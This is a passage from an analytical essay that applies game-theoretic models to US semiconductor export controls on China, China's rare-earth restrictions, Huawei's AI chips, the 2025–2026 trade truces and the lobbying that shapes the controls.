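When substitution is cheap, a complete ban leads China to replace everything, so the United States loses sales and gains nothing. When substitution is expensive, a complete ban is the best policy. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about k.

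Washington has an incentive to abandon the mild control in the first row. Once China has built enough to replace 40% of the blocked chips, Washington would get 4 by switching to a complete ban, compared with 1.6 from keeping its word. If Beijing expects this switch, it will build for a ban from the start. Its best plan is to replace slightly more than 80% of the blocked chips, because beyond that point the controls do Washington more harm than good. A mild control slows substitution only if Beijing believes it will stay mild, and Beijing has little reason to believe this after four years in which Washington has tightened, loosened and suspended controls.

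### How a ban brings in new suppliers

Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, looks at companies rather than governments. The model was inspired by a 2019 dispute in which Japan cut off exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japanese firms had a monopoly on these materials, but in Park's account the Korean manufacturers found new suppliers and the monopoly weakened.

The model has one dominant supplier, two manufacturers that buy from it, and two weaker suppliers that could enter the market if they improved their technology. At first the weaker suppliers stay out, because the dominant supplier can undercut anything they offer and they would never earn back their investment. A manufacturer can threaten to finance one of the weaker suppliers, and if the threat is believable, the dominant supplier cuts its price just enough to keep the customer.

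Then the dominant firm's government bans sales to one of the manufacturers. The dominant firm can no longer undercut rivals for that manufacturer's business, so the manufacturer makes a deal with a weaker supplier and the two share the investment. When the ban ends, that money is already spent and the new supplier is in business. Park assumes production costs nothing, so competition drives the price to zero. The dominant firm loses all its profit from the manufacturer it was banned from selling to and some of its profit from the other one.

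The manufacturer can gain a lot from this. Let σ measure how easily the two manufacturers' products can replace each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If one manufacturer gets its inputs free while the other still pays the monopoly price, its profit rises by a factor of

((4 − σ)/(2 − σ))².

That is a factor of 4 when σ is 0 and 9 when σ is 1.

Suppose that σ is 0, so profit rises from 1 to 4 per period, and that the manufacturer gives each period half the weight of the one before. The old arrangement is then worth 2 and the new one 8. If financing a new supplier costs 6.5, switching is worth only 1.5, so the manufacturer stays with the old supplier. A one-period ban reduces the value of waiting for that supplier from 2 to 1, so the manufacturer switches. A two-period ban reduces it to 0.5, and the manufacturer would then pay up to 7.5 for a new supplier. This is why Park doubts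 that longer bans work better: a customer can wait out a short ban, but a long one gives it time to recover the cost of doing without the old supplier.

A ban does work in the model if the dominant firm, or its government, can win over nearly all the possible entrants through takeovers, partnerships or payments. The target then loses its whole profit during the ban and afterwards goes back to paying the monopoly price. Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, finds a similar condition in past controls. Controls on nuclear technology worked comparatively well because the suppliers dominated the supply chain and cooperated. Supercomputer suppliers were also dominant but cooperated less, and the encryption controls of the 1990s had neither dominant suppliers nor cooperation among them. Goswami expects the chip controls to speed up China's search for independence and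 split the world into two separate technology markets.

Park's model fits the Korean case better than it fits AI chips because it assumes that a better input makes production cheaper without making the final product more attractive. Park cites purer industrial materials as an input that fits this assumption and fast computer chips as one that does not. An AI developer with slower chips may end up with a worse model as well as higher costs. In a footnote, Park concedes that the old supplier's better technology and lower costs would probably drive the newcomers out eventually. The lock-in may therefore last only a few years unless somebody protects the newcomers.

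A chipmaker with large factories also needs big orders to bring its costs down, and a newcomer can't get them while the market leader is taking them all. When a ban stops the leader from selling, those orders go to the newcomer.

### What happened to trade and output

If China is replacing what it can't buy from the United States, the change should appear in its imports. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, examines monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers 32 types of semiconductor product and four rounds of US controls, in June 2020, August and October 2022, and November 2023, but excludes restrictions on named companies such as Huawei.

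The researchers compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the pandemic had already disrupted the chip trade. The remaining difference is the effect of the controls, as long as nothing else changed Chinese demand for exactly those products at the same time.

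They found that US chip exports to China fell by about 22%, though this preferred estimate is only weakly significant. Another estimate puts the fall at 36%. An export tax of 4 to 7% would have had a similar effect. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China showed no clear change, but the other exporters sold 66% more equipment there than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly $11.45 billion a year. A stricter test reduces the increase to about 37%. European exports of equipment rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%. Only Taiwan sold less, with equipment down 38% and chips down 26%.

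Companies that plan to make their own chips would buy equipment this way. But some of the buying was probably a rush to get ahead of Dutch and Japanese controls, and buyers can't repeat it once those controls are in force. The trade categories also combine advanced machines with older ones, and Chinese buyers who couldn't get ASML's best machines reportedly ordered more of the older models still on sale.

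China's share of the world's chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023. Bonnet and colleagues think this came mainly from factories that Beijing had planned long before. China's main semiconductor fund had allocated about $20 billion in a first phase and $28 billion in a second that began in 2019. Chinese chip exports fell at the same time, so the extra output seems to have stayed in China. These figures cover all chips, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines, so we can't tell from them whether the controls held back advanced chips.

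Studies of individual companies suggest the same. According to Bonnet and colleagues, Crosignani and colleagues (2026) found that American suppliers dropped restricted Chinese customers and then had lower profits, market value and employment, while the Chinese firms reorganised their supply chains. Bonnet and colleagues also summarise a study that found more innovation among Chinese companies that had relied on US imports, and less among their American suppliers. Neither result proves the controls were a mistake. In a theoretical model by Clayton and colleagues (2024), a dominant country can be right to restrict exports even when its own companies lose, because it also cares about power.

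### China's AI chips in 2026

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By June 2026, Deng expected the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of chips for AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei's orders point to 60% growth in its AI chip revenue in 2026, from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

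Huawei is also moving faster than it planned. Its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the version for training models will arrive nine months early. Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, describes how the company tries to make up for weaker chips by linking many of them into large clusters and producing its own memory.

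Chinese chips can sell well in a market short of American ones without being good. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Even that output depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smugglers have brought in. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

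Epoch AI expects China's memory production to grow enough by 2030 to narrow this shortage. Huawei's main problem would then be the processor itself, because without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines it cannot use the manufacturing processes that pack circuits most densely. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, even if everything goes to plan.

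The gap in total compute is also wide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. Five American companies had 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ownership figures leave out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, so they understate the compute those developers can use.

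China lags much less in AI models than in compute. In July 2026 the leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind closed ones. A country with a twentieth of the compute should be further behind if compute were all that mattered. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can replace some of the missing hardware with better methods. DeepSeek, for example, used memory more efficiently and trained partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that the chip shortage encouraged Chinese developers to find such methods.

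This weakens the case that chips are a permanent chokepoint, but less than it may seem. American developers can use efficient methods too, and can get more out of those methods because they have more chips. A single strong model also doesn't show how many experiments its developer can run or how many customers it can serve. Camba notes that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs for lack of chips. The controls haven't stopped China from building models close to the best, but they probably limit how many it can build and how widely it can use them.

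### Beijing turns American chips away

Washington began allowing sales of the H200 again in 2026, and Beijing then restricted its import. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted the companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

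AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She didn't say why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter, about 80% of what Huawei can expect to earn from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026. Without import limits, the H200 might quickly have taken customers from Huawei.

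Park's footnote suggests why Beijing would keep most H200s out. New suppliers that grow under a ban can lose their customers to the old supplier when the ban ends. Keeping most H200s out protects Huawei's orders and gives the company time to improve. The lock-in then comes from government policy rather than the market, and it can outlast the newcomers' cost disadvantage.

Chinese companies pay for this protection. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow. Those orders are worth over $35 billion at list prices, nearly three times Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips for the year. The companies evidently still want American hardware, and the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips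 can't yet match.

Beijing's limits on imports make it harder to keep China dependent by selling it slightly older chips. Camba argued in January 2026 that such sales discourage Beijing from abandoning American designs altogether, but ten months later Beijing was turning most of the H200s away. The limits also weaken a common objection to the controls, that they cost American companies the Chinese market. If Beijing would have kept most of the chips out anyway, American companies lose fewer sales to a ban.

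It is hard to tell whether Beijing would have done the same without US chip restrictions. It might have, since its plans for a domestic chip industry go back to at least 2014. But a government whose supply has been cut off once has more reason to expect it to happen again, and a few months of permitted sales do little to change that.

### If decisive AI comes first

Controls that wear out can still succeed if they last long enough. Amodei's case requires only a temporary lead. It depends on very powerful AI arriving before substitution ends that lead, and on the leader being able to use that AI to stay ahead.

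Suppose the controls are worth 18 to the United States (the figure in RAND's example) if AGI arrives while they still deny China compute. If AGI arrives after China has replaced American chips, the controls leave the United States worse off by 12, because it has lost sales and leverage and faces a stronger Chinese industry. The controls are worthwhile if the chance that AGI arrives before then is above 12/(12 + 18), or 40%. The table shows this chance for different forecasts.

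| Years until substitution | 5% chance of AGI each year | 10% chance each year | 20% chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |

Two people can therefore agree about China's chip industry and still disagree about the controls because they expect AGI at different times. If substitution is five years away, someone who puts the chance of AGI at 20% a year should support the controls, while someone who puts it at 5% should not. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will still be three to four years behind in 2030, which supports the controls if Amodei is right that the critical period ends by then. The forecast is a much weaker reason for them if AGI is more likely to arrive in the 2040s.

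The 12 should include only the harm the controls cause. If China would have built its own industry at nearly the same speed anyway, that harm might be closer to 4, and a chance of only about 18% would be enough to make the controls worthwhile. Evidence that China was already committed to self-sufficiency therefore strengthens the case for restricting, even though it also means the restrictions won't last.

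When AGI arrives also affects which goods are worth withholding. A chip adds compute as soon as its owner installs it, while a lithography machine adds compute only after someone has built a factory around it. Chips therefore matter most if AGI is two years away, but the machines matter more if it is ten years away. In that case, a government might even sell chips to reduce demand for Chinese ones while withholding the tools to make them. The surge in equipment sales that Bonnet and colleagues measured is therefore most worrying for people who expect AGI to take a long time.

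The calculation assumes that a lead at the right moment is decisive. Chinese models are only months behind, so the lead would have to compound very quickly to be decisive, as Amodei expects it to.

### Which chokepoint lasts longer

China's control over rare earths can weaken in the same way. When China cut supplies to Japan during a dispute in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers and invested in production abroad. Camba expects this to happen again. The United States has about 1.8 million tonnes of reserves, Australia and Brazil have far more, and Western engineers worked out the main refining methods decades ago. If planned projects open on time, they could weaken China's position considerably by the early 2030s.

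Production of light rare earths is fairly easy to expand, but heavy ones, such as the dysprosium in fighter jets, will take longer. They need more complex separation, their markets are small, and nearly all the processing is in China. Much of Camba's case also rests on unfinished projects.

For chips, Camba points out that American and allied companies supply about 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment. The controls also keep Chinese firms from learning by working closely with foreign technology, as Huawei once did in telecoms and Tesla's Chinese suppliers did in electric cars. Sales worldwide pay for each new generation of American chips, and the performance of leading US computing systems has doubled roughly every nine months. A replacement for an Nvidia chip has to match a product that keeps getting better, whereas magnets hardly change.

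This is Camba's best argument, and Epoch AI's forecast supports it. But continued improvement in the best chips protects only a relative lead. If Huawei is three to four years behind in 2030, it will be making chips about as good as the ones Nvidia sold in 2026 or 2027. If those are good enough to build AGI, the control will have delayed China's access to such chips but not prevented it, although China might still have too few of them. Park also expects fast technical progress to make it harder for new suppliers to enter the market but to strengthen the lock-in once they do.

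New rare earth producers have the same weakness as Huawei, because China could drive them out of the market by cutting its prices. Camba blames cheap and reliable Chinese imports for much of the West's failure to build its own refineries. Washington has responded much as Beijing has with chips, by lending to mining and magnet companies and taking stakes in some of them.

If Camba's dates are right, the United States will end its dependence first and gain the advantage in a game of chicken. Beijing therefore has reason to use its rare-earth leverage in the next few years, before the new mines and refineries open.

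## What the moves of 2022 to 2026 show about which game is being played

Beijing used its rare-earth leverage in April and October 2025, and both times Washington gave something up. That looks like a game of chicken, but Washington has kept its main chip controls through every dispute since October 2022, which looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### What each view predicts

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
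|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both sides keep restricting, and threats don't move them | A government lifts a control under threat |
| Chicken | Both escalate, then one or both give way | A long, complete cut-off that neither side tries to end |
| Stag hunt | One concession leads to another as trust grows | A government restricts when it expects the other to share |
| Substitution | China builds its own chips and stops bargaining for American ones | China gives up something valuable to get American technology |

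These predictions overlap. A truce can also last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and China can build its own chips in either game.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from moments when one government could be fairly sure what the other would do. A government that expected the other to restrict should have given way only if the game was chicken, and one that expected the other to share should have shared only if the game was a stag hunt.

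### 2022 to 2024: both sides restrict

The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and later added graphite and antimony. In December 2024 it moved from licences to a ban aimed at the United States alone. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the wider chip controls. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite.

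The ban covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), exporters could not, in principle, send the United States any such goods related to gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials. Officials would check more closely who was buying graphite and why.

None of this made Washington loosen its controls. A month after the ban, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule. The United States faced a rival that was clearly restricting exports, and it tightened its own controls, as a country in a prisoner's dilemma should. China's behavior fits the model less well, because it waited until 2023 to restrict any minerals. Under the basic prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it should have done so at once.

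The episode is only weak evidence against chicken, though. Shortages of gallium and antimony inconvenienced American buyers but did far less damage than the magnet shortage of 2025, so the two governments had probably not come close to a collision. The episode is also consistent with a stag hunt, since mutual restriction is one of that game's equilibria.

### April to July 2025: the first retreat

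China began requiring licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025 in response to tariffs, not chip controls. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) describes the requirement as retaliation for the "Liberation Day" tariffs President Trump announced at the start of that month. China also put 16 American entities on its export control list and banned the sale of dual-use goods to them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The United States halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

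The two governments met in Geneva in May, while some carmakers were running out of magnets. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) calls their agreement the first joint statement on trade in many years. China agreed to cut its tariffs and end its retaliation, and the United States kept a baseline tariff. Within weeks they were in dispute again, and Washington restricted exports of chip-design software, ethane and aviation equipment. By the end of July it had lifted those restrictions, magnet exports were recovering, and Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 again.

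This episode is much closer to chicken. Both sides escalated, factories closed, and both sides retreated within about four months. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, Washington would have put up with the shortage. But Washington gave up only recent measures: tariffs, a few weeks-old restrictions and a three-month-old ban on one chip. It kept its limits on better chips, which dated from 2022 and 2023.

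The episode also contradicts an assumption in all the models, that China withholds minerals because the United States withholds chips. Here China withheld minerals because of tariffs, and chips became part of the dispute later. A government trying to predict the next mineral cut-off therefore has to watch trade policy as well as chip policy.

### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule on listed companies' subsidiaries. On 9 October China answered with a much larger package, which sharply widened its rare-earth controls and, as AsiaOne reports, added new ones on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology. Trump then threatened China with a new 100% tariff.

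The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) describes a fairly direct exchange in which China would pause the new rare-earth controls and the United States, by Beijing's account, would roll back its wider restrictions on Chinese companies. Each suspension was to last a year. Fortune (2025) adds that Washington dropped the plan for a 100% tariff.

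The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the other terms. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year for the next three years, suspend its retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies.

This episode fits chicken better than any of the others. The truce came a month after the American rule. After 9 October Washington could be fairly sure that China would restrict exports, and it gave way. Beijing gave way too, but only after retaliating, as a government would if it wanted a reputation for hitting back.

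In the deal, both governments dropped their newest restrictions and kept their older ones. None of the four American concessions listed by the White House changes the limits on AI chips. The Express Tribune reports that in May 2026 China's controls of April 2025 still tightly restricted exports of some rare earths, although the White House had claimed that new general licences meant the "de facto removal" of every Chinese mineral control since 2023.

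To represent this, the game needs to give each country three moves instead of two: share, restrict partly or restrict fully. The table shows one country's payoffs, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| This country's move | The other shares | The other restricts partly | The other restricts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restrict partly | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Restrict fully | 5 | 3 | −2 |

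The choice between sharing and partial restriction is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by restricting partly, whatever the other does, so neither shares. With sharing ruled out, the choice between partial and full restriction is a game of chicken. A country gains by restricting fully if the other restricts only partly, but the result is disastrous if both restrict fully.

If the game were played only once, partial restriction on both sides wouldn't hold, because either country could get 3 instead of 2 by escalating. It can hold if the game repeats and a country that escalates first faces full restriction in every later round. That country's best reply is then to return to partial restriction, which gives it 1 per round instead of 2. Escalating gains it 1 once and loses it 1 in every later round, so it has no reason to escalate if it gives the next round at least half the weight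 of the current one.

The threat behind this truce is believable on its own, unlike the threat in the two-move game of chicken. The country carrying it out gets a payoff of 3 per round for as long as the other stays at partial restriction, so it has no reason to stop.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

By spring 2026 the truce had lasted half a year. If the two governments were playing a stag hunt, the truce should have built some trust by then, and they should have begun to ease the restrictions they had kept at Busan.

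Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year and reopened its market to American beef. The two governments also set up a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips. The document doesn't mention chip controls.

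The two governments' accounts differed on minerals. The White House announced that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, as well as its restrictions on equipment for processing rare earths. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements did not mention this. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) found that China defended its mineral controls as lawful and said it reviewed compliant applications for civilian use. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) also found that the two sides differed on next steps on rare earths, although the White House had adopted Xi's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability".

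So the easing spread to aircraft and beef but not to strategic goods. Someone who believes in the stag hunt could reply that the two sides need to build trust first. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said of farm trade in November that both sides may want to begin with something easy because early results can build more trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That is reasonable, but the truce was a year old by then and the two governments still hadn't extended the easing to strategic goods.

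The summit fits the substitution view better. Washington had eased its policy on the H200 in January. If China had badly wanted American chips, it might have bought as many as it could and bargained for better ones. Instead, China went on to keep most H200s out. Chips might still have come up in private, since the White House document lists only what Washington chose to announce.

### September 2026: a shorter truce

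Xi visited Washington in late September, and the two governments extended their truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, to 10 January 2027. *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they needed more time for a potentially bigger trade deal. They also agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, alongside the AI dialogue and incident channel. China welcomed the extension as a source of stability, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

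The second truce was for two months, while the first was for a year. If trust had been growing, one might have expected the second to be at least as long. Bessent's explanation may fully account for the difference, but a shorter truce also lets each side threaten again sooner.

The truce also did not stop Washington from adding other kinds of restrictions. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry objected.

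### November 2026: the newest test

The events of November happened in quick succession.

- 9 November: The Bureau of Industry and Security extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. China does the same for its October 2025 package, and keeps its measures against the 16 American entities suspended for two more months.
- 16 November: The bureau files the remote-access rule.
- 17 November: China's foreign and commerce ministries condemn the rule.
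- 19 November: The rule takes effect, as Morrison Foerster notes, and on the same day Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 24 November: China extends the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027.

The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but produced few results, and it left the dispute over chips unresolved. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to the Chinese account in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the two sides promised an action plan for a stable relationship and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Xi said they should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately to keep them from escalating.

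Beijing's words were harsher than its actions. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". The rule still took effect two days later.

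China could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other minerals lapse on 28 November. Instead, it renewed the suspension five days after the American rule took effect. On the same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

The American rule was a significant provocation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented data centres overseas would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to the Straits Times. How much of that supply the rule cuts off depends on how strictly Washington enforces it.

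This looks like chicken again, with China giving way. Washington restricted despite the threat, and Beijing kept its minerals flowing. The stag hunt fits poorly, because a player in that game wouldn't restrict when it had good reason to expect the other side to share. Washington had that reason on 9 November, when China had just renewed its own suspensions, but it restricted a week later.

The evidence for the substitution view is mixed. Beijing would hardly have protested so loudly if it no longer cared about American compute. But it seems to care more about the chips its companies rent abroad than about H200s at home, perhaps because renting takes orders away from Huawei less visibly.

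| Episode | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Fits | Not really tested | Possible | Not really tested |
| April to July 2025 | Fits the older chip controls only | Fits | Weak: pressure, not trust, brought the easing | Against: China wanted design software back |
| September and October 2025 | Fits the older controls only | Fits best | Against | Against: China bargained over the Affiliates Rule |
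| May 2026 | Fits the older controls | Says little | Weak: easing stopped at ordinary goods | Fits |
| November 2026 | Fits the United States, not China | Fits, with China giving way | Against | Mixed |

Chicken best fits the new restrictions, which each government has been willing to drop or leave unanswered, while the prisoner's dilemma better fits the older restrictions. Washington has loosened some of the older ones, as it did for the H200, but it has not traded them away at any summit.

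### Why the moves don't settle the payoffs

Several motives could lead a government to make the same move. Washington may have suspended the Affiliates Rule because it feared a magnet shortage, because companies that stood to lose from the rule or the shortage lobbied for the suspension, or because officials decided the rule was less useful than they had thought. Only the first motive is evidence of chicken, and the motives can overlap, since a carmaker lobbies hardest when it is about to run out of magnets.

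China's renewal in November is equally hard to interpret. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was showing patience while the United States decided what it wanted, and that it still had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that China had planned the extension in advance and announced it early to send Trump a message. Xi may also want to avoid a trade war before a leadership congress in 2027.

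Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offers another explanation. She told China Money Network that officials in Beijing think divisions inside the US administration helped cause the new curbs, which makes Trump worth keeping as a friend. There is some evidence of such divisions. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month.

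If García Herrero is right, Beijing wasn't sure that Washington would keep restricting. Its restraint is then much weaker evidence of chicken, because a country in a prisoner's dilemma might also wait before retaliating. In the basic dilemma table, China gets 1 per period if it shares while the United States restricts, 2 if both restrict and 3 if both share. Suppose each period lasts two months, China gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and retaliation would end the truce for good.

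If China retaliates now, it gets 2 in every period, which adds up to 20. If it waits, it gets 1 in this period. With probability u the United States then withdraws its rule, and China gets 3 in every later period. Otherwise China retaliates after all and gets 2. Waiting is therefore worth

1 + 9(2 + u),

which is more than 20 once u is above one ninth. A China in a prisoner's dilemma should wait if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that Trump will reverse the rule. With the payoffs of chicken, it should hold back even if it sees no chance of a reversal.

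The renewal should therefore shift an observer's view only a little. If China was 80% likely to renew under the payoffs of chicken and 50% likely under those of a prisoner's dilemma, someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of chicken at 62%. Further renewals would raise that figure, but by less than independent evidence would, because the same hope of a reversal could explain all of them.

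China's retaliation in October 2025 is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a game of chicken. It could have come from a government that preferred a cut-off to giving way, or from one that dreaded a cut-off and wanted Washington to believe its threats.

The payoffs can also change between episodes. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that before the Beijing summit the US Supreme Court had struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs. The ruling weakened one American threat even though neither government's goals had changed. New mines, larger stockpiles or better Chinese chips would also weaken one side's threats, so a government that gave way in 2025 might hold out in 2027.

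Some observations would help to tell the motives apart:

- If fear of a collision drives concessions, they should follow shortages and become rarer as stocks grow.
- If lobbying drives them, they should favour the products of the companies that lobby, and they should come even when nobody is making a threat. Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, a month after China had suspended its October package, so fear of losing rare earths is not an obvious explanation for it.
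- If officials have changed their minds about a control, they should be willing to repeal it and not just suspend it, and they should ask for little in return. Neither government has done this with the measures it suspended at Busan.
- If a government is only waiting for the other to reverse itself, its restraint should end when that hope does.

The last of these may become clear soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, the main suspensions expire on 10 January, and the mineral ban returns on 28 January unless Beijing renews its suspension. If Washington makes clear that the remote-access rule will stay and China renews anyway, chicken becomes a much better description of China's position. If China lets the ban return, it was probably waiting during the suspension.

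A separate American investigation could make the test's result hard to interpret. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish an inquiry into Chinese overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs. If China restricted mineral exports after new tariffs, it would be hard to tell whether it was responding to them or to chip controls.

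## Whether Washington can keep its own controls in place

In every game so far, the United States has been one player with one ranking of outcomes. But chip companies, members of Congress, government departments and the president rank the outcomes differently from one another. Washington may therefore drop a control even when keeping it is the best move for the country whatever China does.

### Who pays for a control

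Suppose a chip control brings the United States a security gain of 18 whatever China does, and costs American chip companies 10 in lost profit. The country gains 8 overall, so restricting is dominant. But the gain spreads thinly over the whole population, while the loss falls on a few companies that know what they are losing and can afford lobbyists. Let b be the extra weight their lobbying leads the president to give their losses. To him, the control is worth

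18 − 10(1 + b) = 8 − 10b,

which is negative once b is above 0.8. A president who counts the companies' losses double (b = 1) would lift a control that makes the country better off.

Lobbying costs little compared with the sales at stake. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that Nvidia spent $5 million fighting one of his bills. Nvidia recently sold $2.4 billion worth of its less advanced chips to China in one quarter. If half of that was profit, $5 million of lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one such quarter's sales by half a percentage point.

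Other people in Washington have a negative b. A senator whose voters worry about China and don't work for chip companies may barely count Nvidia's losses. Who makes the decision therefore matters. For most chip controls, the president decides, because the Bureau of Industry and Security answers to him and can change its rules without a vote.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rules blocked its earlier models for that market. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant the licences.

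Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, credit the decision to allow H20 sales to China to months of pressure from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 was part of the deal to resume shipments of rare-earth magnets. Both explanations may be right, since a president who already wants to please a company will more readily offer its product as a concession.

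In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. AMD agreed to the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20%. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences.

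In December 2025, Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In eight months, the administration had gone from blocking the H20 to offering China a chip more than six times as powerful by the bureau's main measure. Congress hadn't voted on any of these changes.

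The January 2026 rule set the terms for case-by-case licences, and a new 25% tariff on some imported advanced chips gave the government a way to collect its share of the money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule requires an American laboratory to test the chips before they go to China, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the United States.

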